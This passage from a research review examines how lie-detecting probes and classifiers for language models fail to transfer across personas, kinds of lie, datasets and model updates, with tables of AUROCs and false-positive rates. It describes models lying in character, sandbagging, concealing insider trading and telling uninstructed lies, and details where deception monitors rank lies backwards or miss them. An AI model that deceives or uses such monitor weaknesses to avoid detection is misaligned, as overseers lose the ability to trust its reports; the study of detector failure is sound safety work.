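The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the recovery was 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

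This supports the comparison with a mood, although the probes detected correct answers rather than deception. Transfer was most reliable in the middle layers and less predictable in later ones. That may explain why Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit, which read the final layer, reversed almost completely between the ally and the rival.

### How deeply a persona changes the model

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied richer characters than Mallen's Bob, who is only a name attached to one kind of error. Working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, they used ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as the claim by Darwin's contemporaries that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and others on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

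They scored the statements with truth probes, which predict whether a statement is true and do not test for deception. On their scale, 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When a prompt alone set the persona, the model took on the character every time, but the character's false beliefs still scored close to other falsehoods. The persona did have some effect, since those beliefs scored slightly higher than falsehoods the character would have rejected.

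The effects of training varied widely in size. The table includes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations.

| Training | Movement of relevant falsehoods towards "true" | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Cosine between old and new truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 0.82 or more |
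| Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains on self-descriptions | +0.12 | 62% | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 0.58 |

The falsehoods in the last row are a different case because the shift there comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. The table still suggests that whether a detector follows a model across personas depends on how the persona was created, since prompting a character is like a change of mood, while deeper training starts to produce something more like a new person.

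The rotations in the last column could weaken a frozen probe. Under the round-cloud formula, an AUROC of 0.98 would fall to about 0.80 at a cosine of 0.40 and to about 0.89 at a cosine of 0.58. But the old truth probe still registered the shift under emergent misalignment at least as strongly as a retrained one. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than anything like belief.

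### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether lie detectors flag the false things that such characters say. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says consistently as its default assistant, even if the character would believe it. They admit that this is not a clear case of deception, but argue that users receive the same false content either way.

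The experiment used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a phlogiston chemist and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as the assistant and once in character. In these data every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers under the persona prompt and, as a control, under the assistant prompt.

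The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. It includes probes from Goldowsky-Dill and from Cooney, and one by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave that was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
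| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Both replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

The first and third probes scored below chance when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Pasting in text that the model had not written under that prompt cannot be the main cause, because these probes did well when both answers followed the assistant prompt.

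A better explanation is that the probes partly detect whether an answer follows instructions, as a flat-earther persona's false answer does. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with sums. In one example, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and they compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. The first probe in the table had an AUROC of 0.170 and the third 0.141, so both usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instructions as more honest.

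Their own probe was trained on simple facts and on questions where the prompt orders the model always to say "No", or always "Yes", and that answer is wrong. The training data include both the obedient answer and the correct one, so obedience no longer predicts honesty. The probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, but its score of 0.976 on the personas is good evidence that a probe can still read the assistant's knowledge while the model plays a character.

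The repair is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on the bracket test and two other tests for unwanted cues, but only 0.171 when both answers shared a persona prompt, so some other cue must be misleading it. The new probe was weakest on fictional characters, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3 27B. The training data describes that world at length, and von Klinski and colleagues suggest that its facts may be entangled with real ones.

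A probe's accuracy on its own persona may also be a poor guide to how well it transfers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on seven personas of Gemma-3-27B to predict which tasks each one preferred. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than their shared preferences alone would have. The contrarian's probe transferred best even though it was the least accurate on its own persona, and the slacker's probe showed the opposite pattern. Although this study tested preferences rather than lies, a lie probe chosen for its accuracy on the default assistant might also transfer poorly.

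### Losses on a new kind of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on different kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four open-weight models. *The Geometry of Lies* reports results for Llama-3.3-70B on five of these datasets, using probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The probes in the two columns were trained the same way but at different layers.

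| Kind of lie | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading another party in a game | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| False statements on instruction | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.936 |

At layer 20, the probe ranked denials of knowledge almost entirely backwards, scoring lies below honest answers. At layer 40, it ranked them very well but ranked insider trading backwards. Choosing the better layer for a particular kind of lie would have required examples of it. Even though the layer-40 probe ranked knowledge denials very well, it caught none of the 139 lies in that dataset when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

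*The Geometry of Lies* also describes probes that were each trained on one of six datasets, counting the instruction pairs as the sixth. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and six of the 30 transfers scored below chance.

Probes have transferred less well on smaller models. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on role-play, insider trading or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. Across 30 transfers to a different dataset, the average was 0.468. When tested on sandbagging, every probe trained on role-play tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. However, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the text, so the probes used the activations of small models reading another model's lies. The datasets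 also differed in format, with free dialogue in one and multiple-choice answers in another.

Detectors other than linear probes can also have this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. On the half of the lie types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the half left out, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the unmodified model.

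Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that hid their chess skill, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. A model may be unable to inspect why it gave an answer, so training it to report the reason cannot work. Some supposed lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user when unsure. And a persona may change what the model takes to be true, in which case some labels are wrong and the detector learns to detect the change of context. Sturgeon's results make the third explanation less likely for ordinary prompts, since prompted characters barely moved the truth scores. Wrong labels are still a concern, because GPT-5 changed about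 a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them.

### What a score far below 0.5 means

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe still separates lies from honest statements but ranks them in reverse. Multiplying its scores by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but one needs labelled lies of the new kind to know that the sign should change.

A simple model shows how such a reversal can happen even when the deception signal stays the same. Suppose lies differ from honest answers by one standard deviation along a deception direction. In the training data, they also differ by two standard deviations along the direction of some cue, such as following an instruction. If the noise is equal in every direction, the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, 2). In new data where the cue accompanies honest answers instead, the difference between lies and honest answers becomes (1, −2).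 The separation along the probe is then

(1×1 + 2×(−2)) / √(1² + 2²) = −3/√5 ≈ −1.34

| What the cue accompanies in the new data | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lies, as in training | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honest answers | −1.34 | 0.17 |

A probe that used only the deception signal would score 0.76 in all three cases. It would look worse than the flawed probe in an ordinary held-out test.

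Natarajan and colleagues found an example that fits the last row. In one MASK test, the model speaks for Boeing and has been told to protect the company's reputation. The standard Goldowsky-Dill probe flagged the model's truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

Reversals also make averages misleading. One transfer at 0.9 and another at 0.1 have an average of 0.5, the same average as two probes that detect nothing. Of the 30 transfers that averaged 0.468 on the small models, 11 were below 0.5.

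### Ways to recover the loss

One option is to use more than one detector. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs to train probes for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and overt lying. The best single replacement for the standard probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average score over their ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels.

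They also tested matched probes on synthetic examples whose type they knew in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three probes for only eight. Knowing the kind of lie therefore helps, though less reliably than one would expect from the figure of 0.797. Choosing a matched probe also requires someone to predict how a model will lie.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept one training set and tried to remove its misleading cues. They trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. They found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. A probe trained on the kind of lie being tested did well using only these 100 directions,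 so the directions contained the necessary information but the role-play probe weighted them badly.

| Probe, always trained on role-play | Insider trading (Report) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled lies of the new kind | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows what a good choice of components can achieve, but making that choice requires the labels that a transferred detector is supposed to do without. For the middle row, a language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how widely it would apply. This method closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

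The AUROC of 0.606 for sandbagging is puzzling, because the corresponding figure for the same model was 0.157 in the comparison of five small models. That comparison used activations from about a quarter of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for transfer. The Liars' Bench results changed sharply between layers, so the choice of layer could explain much of the difference, though no one has tested this directly.

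### Building a detector from many personas

Personas can also supply the training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reasoned that a direction shared by many deceptive characters should depend less on any one dataset. They built it as follows:

1. Choose eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Add the default assistant for reference.
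2. Ask every role the same ten questions, most of them about how much damaging information to disclose.
3. Average the model's activations over all of a role's answers to get one vector per role, v_p.
4. Subtract the mean of all the role vectors from each one.
5. Subtract the average honest role from the average deceptive role to get the direction d.

Step 5 requires knowing which roles are meant to be deceptive, but it doesn't require labeling individual answers as lies. Principal component analysis uses neither kind of label, yet its first component separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, and the default assistant fell near the honest roles.

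A new answer with average activation z gets the score z·d. A second method trains an ordinary probe on just three numbers, the answer's positions along the first three components, so the probe has far fewer cues available. On Llama-3.2-3B, the second method improved most transfers among five deception datasets, especially those where ordinary probes did badly, but it lowered some scores on the dataset used for training. The evidence is limited because the test sets had only 40 to 201 answers and the results of a check on Llama-3-8B were only broadly similar.

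Results on larger models are mixed. *The Geometry of Lies* rebuilt the direction d for Llama-3.3-70B, and it averaged 0.832 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes and 0.639 for the three-component method. Adding ten roles concerned with having or denying knowledge raised the direction's average to 0.916. However, about one in six random additions to random sets of roles improved performance on the benchmark as much, so the gain may not be due to the choice of roles.

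A probe trained on several kinds of lie together did about equally well with denials of knowledge left out (0.915 compared with 0.917). In contrast, variety did not help the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues.

The widened direction failed on Qwen2.5-72B, averaging 0.453 against 0.559 for ordinary probes. Only 28% of Qwen's answers were fully in role, but the direction still scored only 0.469 after new prompts raised that share to 69%.

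The direction's success on denials of knowledge in Llama also seems to come largely from wording. In nearly all those lies, the model says it does not know the answer, while most honest answers contain no such statement. Among replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", the direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733). A different direction, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, scored 0.793 and also worked on Mistral but not on Gemma. Since the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, even the better results might reflect the questions rather than what the model knew.

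### Comparing these losses with a change of model

Going by the published averages, a detector's AUROC usually drops more when the kind of lie changes than when the model changes. The table gives AUROCs before and after each change.

| What changed | Property tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to its successors (Tsatsos) | Harmful requests | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.872 to 0.942 |
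| Model family, using shared anchors (*Rift*) | Instructed lies | Not comparable | 0.933 |
| Kind of lie, Llama-3.3-70B (*The Geometry of Lies*) | Lies | 0.983 | 0.732 |
| Kind of lie, fine-tuned detectors (Hopkins and colleagues) | Lies | 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Kind of lie, five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters | Deceptive answers | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.468 |

These figures are not strictly comparable, and the first row doesn't concern deception. Cross-model tests also tend to reuse the same prompts, so any cue in those prompts carries over with the probe, whereas changing the dataset often removes or reverses the cue. The small losses between unrelated models also depend on a conversion such as shared anchors. Without one, the probes that Bakker and Louizos moved between Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

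Comparisons within one study are more useful. In *Rift*, changing the lie format lowered the score more (to 0.873) than changing the model family did (to 0.933), while a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Bakker and Louizos found a similar pattern for safety labels, with a new dataset lowering AUROC more than a new model did. But both of *Rift*'s formats rely on an instruction to lie, and they are much more alike than insider trading and sandbagging are.

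A fairer comparison would train a probe on one kind of lie in one model, then test it on the same kind in a second model and on a different kind in both models. Each model would have to write its own lies, and a separate probe trained on each test condition would show how much signal was available. If the original probe did well only where the kind of lie stayed the same, better coordinate maps would not help much, and the effort would be better spent on more varied examples of lying.

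## What error rates to expect on a new person or model

A lie detector can have an AUROC of 0.93 on a new model and still flag far too many of that model's honest answers, because the scores may have shifted relative to the old threshold. Bakker and Louizos, Duan and Tsatsos all found that performance fell more at particular thresholds than the change in AUROC would suggest. The most detailed measurements come from probes for harmful prompts rather than deception.

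### How a threshold fails while the ranking survives

Suppose that honest answers on the old model have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that lies have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest answers. On the new model, let every score x become kx + a, so that a shifts the scores and k stretches them. The order of the answers stays the same for any positive k, and so does AUROC, but the share of honest answers flagged becomes

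1 − Φ((2.33 − a) / k)

| Change to every score | AUROC | Honest answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Stretched by half (k = 1.5) | 0.98 | 6% | 93% |
| Stretched by half, then up by 1 | 0.98 | 19% | 98% |
| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such changes in real models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and kept both unchanged through 16 public model updates. False positives rose most when Mistral-7B was replaced by its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Detection of harmful prompts also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so anyone who tracked only detection would have thought the probe had improved. A later update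 to the chat version cut detection from 73.8% to 36.5% with hardly any change in AUROC.

Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in all. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. Eight of the ten were among the nine tests that mostly compared base models with their chat versions. Shire and Kim gave the models in those nine tests raw text but usually gave the others chat-formatted prompts, so they could not tell whether the kind of update or the format mattered more.

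Changes in the spread of the benign scores mattered as well as changes in their mean. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the new mean and standard deviation together reproduced the change in false positives to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for the mean alone. In a separate experiment on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than fine-tuning on general instructions did. Honesty training might move a lie detector's false-positive rate in the same way, though nobody tested that here.

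### What it takes to reset a detector

The obvious fix is to put each new person's or model's scores on a common scale, as Davatzikos and colleagues did with each man's scans. This requires data from that person or model, and the right scale can depend on how many of the answers are lies.

The clouds from the example above show why. Standardizing the scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If half the training answers are lies, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.80, so the threshold of 2.33 becomes (2.33 − 1.5) / 1.80 = 0.46. Suppose the detector is then applied to a second model with the same clouds, but the scores are standardized on ordinary use, where 1% of answers are lies. The mean is now 0.03 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so the standardized threshold of 0.46 corresponds to an original score of only 0.51. The false-positive rate,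 which is the share of honest answers that score above the threshold, rises from 1% to about 31%, even though the two models behave identically.

Shire and Kim found the same effect when they re-standardized the inputs to their probes. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the false positive rate stayed between 1.0 and 1.7 times the target. With 1% harmful prompts, the rate was about 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other.

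Resetting the probe's threshold was simpler and worked better. The new threshold was chosen to flag 1% of 1,000 stored benign prompts run through the updated model. In the nine tests of this method, false positives returned to within about 2% of the target rate, but detection did not always recover. On the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, slightly less than before the update.

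This repair is harder for deception, because someone has to collect new answers from each new model and establish that they are honest. Easy factual questions are a convenient source, but honest answers to them may score differently from honest answers given under pressure. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which concerns detectors for jailbreak prompts, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-positive rate when benign inputs change.

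A classifier transferred through a coordinate map still needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim fitted maps from updated models back to the old ones, much as Duan had done. The maps preserved AUROC, but an ordinary linear map left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases. A map restricted to rotations and reflections missed by that much in 13 of the 27.

### When lies are rare

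A rise in false positives does the most damage when few answers are lies. If a share π of answers are lies, and the detector catches a share D of lies and flags a share F of honest answers, then the share of flags that are real lies is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies and a detector catches 90 of them, a 1% false-positive rate means it also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest answers. In that case, 90 of its 189 flags are correct. At a 10% rate, it flags 990 honest answers, and only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct.

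| False-positive rate | Flags that are real lies, if 1% of answers are lies | Flags that are real lies, if half are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 90% |
| 30% | 3% | 75% |

Many test sets contain similar numbers of lies and honest answers, as in the last column. A detector with a 10% false-positive rate looks reliable on such a set, but in ordinary use, where lies are rarer, a reviewer might have to read twelve flagged answers to find one lie.

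False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false-positive rate per item becomes 40% for a ten-item task if errors are independent and any flag raises the alarm. Under the same assumptions, a 1% rate per answer becomes nearly 10% over ten answers. Errors within one conversation are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but a rate measured on single answers should not be assumed to hold for whole conversations.

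### Detectors moved to a new dataset

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from July 2026, reports false-positive rates for deception itself. The study used lie detectors to decide which examples deserve careful review when people train a model on preferences between replies:

1. Train a linear probe on activations from a model's middle layer to separate deceptive replies from truthful ones.
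2. Apply it to pairs of replies to the same query, one truthful and one deceptive.
3. Send flagged replies to an expensive labeller who recognizes lies. A cheap labeller, who tends to prefer an undetected lie to the truth, judges the rest. The researchers simulated both labellers.
4. Use the resulting preferences to train a reward model, and train the language model to earn high rewards from it.

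The pairs came from DolusChat, a dataset in which an AI assistant has awkward information, for example that new irrigation equipment falls far short of the manufacturer's claims, and a user asks about it. When the probe's training data also came from DolusChat, it flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies while detecting 90% of lies, for all models with more than 1 billion parameters.

The researchers then trained probes on MASK and applied them to DolusChat. Transfer worked tolerably for Llama models, though with more false positives than before. For Qwen models, the false-positive rate exceeded 30% at 90% detection. The rate for Llama models rose when the probe had to catch more lies, reaching roughly 50% for the 8-billion-parameter model at 99% detection.

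These figures describe a change of dataset in two model families. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, so the results don't show what happens when a probe moves from Llama to Qwen. The rise comes partly from weaker separation, not only from a shifted threshold, because false positives tended to be higher where AUROC was lower. The false-positive rate can be high even when AUROC looks good. Under the round-cloud formula, an AUROC of about 0.90 corresponds to catching 90% of lies at a 30% false-positive rate.

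The method may explain part of the difference between the model families. For the main MASK test, the researchers added a turn in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. Adding this turn raised AUROC on MASK slightly for Llama but lowered it for Qwen.

The false positives did little harm to the training. The final models' rates of undetected deception were close to those obtained with DolusChat probes, especially at high detection rates. But half of the replies in this set-up were lies, so even at a 30% false-positive rate three-quarters of the flags were correct. In ordinary use, lies would make up a smaller share of replies, so a larger share of a monitor's flags would be wrong.

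A 90% detection rate measured on lies a model was instructed to tell is also a poor basis for predicting how many uninstructed lies a detector will catch. The researchers collected lies that Llama models told when instructed to deceive and lies they told without being instructed to. At the threshold in use, the detector caught only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Many of these uninstructed lies were subtle, though, and some disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did.

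### Counting minds instead of answers

To predict how well a detector will work on a new model, we need to know how much its performance varies between models. In estimating that variation, each model counts as one observation, however many answers it gives.

Define success in advance, for example as catching at least 80% of lies while flagging at most 2% of honest answers. Let p be the share of models in some population on which the detector would succeed. If researchers draw n models independently, the chance that it succeeds on all of them is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%:

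p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Targets tested, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 33 | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |

*Rift* used three models, Bakker and Louizos used six for most of their tasks, and Lee and colleagues analysed 33 people. Even a perfect record in *Rift* could not have ruled out failure on more than half of all models. None of the three studies had a perfect record on every test, and failures quickly reduce the lower bound on the success rate, which is 42% for five successes out of six.

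The formula assumes independent draws, but models from one family often share an architecture, training data and a developer's methods. If a detector works on one Llama model, it is more likely to work on another. A common approximation for the effective number of models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Six models in three families of two count as four if ρ is 0.5, which lowers the bound from 61% to about 47%. If members of a family always succeed or fail together, the six count as three. The same problem affects studies of updates. Shire and Kim warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow because some of their update pairs share a model.

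Researchers also don't choose models at random. They use models whose activations they can read, which are usually open-weight and often small. The model someone wants to monitor may be larger, newer and trained differently. The bound doesn't account for that difference, just as a test on 33 young adults doesn't account for how a habitual liar in his sixties might differ from them.

Adding more prompts does very little to improve the estimate of a detector's average false-positive rate across models. Suppose the average is 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between models. The table shows the standard error of the estimate.

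| Models | Honest answers from each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.0 point |

Testing ten times as many models cuts the error in the estimated average error rate by two-thirds, while collecting a hundred times as many answers barely reduces it. Even if the average were known exactly, the error rate on the next model would still be uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

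### What to report for a new model

Many answers from one model are useful for measuring the detector's error rates on that model. Gao shows why a validation should report those rates directly. A probe that predicted whether an AI agent would follow a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

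Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor should specify eight things, including what it predicts, what counts as one alarm and how someone chose the threshold. For a lie detector on a new model, a useful report would include:

- The exact model version, prompt format and personas tested, along with the kinds of lie and how the researchers established that each answer was a lie or honest.
- The threshold, fixed before the test, and any data from the new model used to set it or to rescale the scores, including the share of lies in that data.
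- The number of lies caught and honest answers flagged at that threshold, with confidence intervals, for each kind of lie separately.
- The false-alarm rate per conversation, if one flagged answer is enough to trigger a review.
- The results of a probe trained on the new model and of a text-only baseline on the same answers.
- The share of flags likely to be real lies at several plausible rates of lying.
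- The number of unrelated model families on which the detector has worked and failed, with the worst result as well as the average.

The sample must also be large enough to support the claimed error rate. By the same formula as for models, zero false alarms in 59 independent honest answers supports a false-alarm rate below 5%, and supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 such answers. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent safe cases were available for setting a threshold, too few to guarantee even a 10% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. The monitor therefore issued no alarms, and Gao did not count the absence of false alarms as a success.
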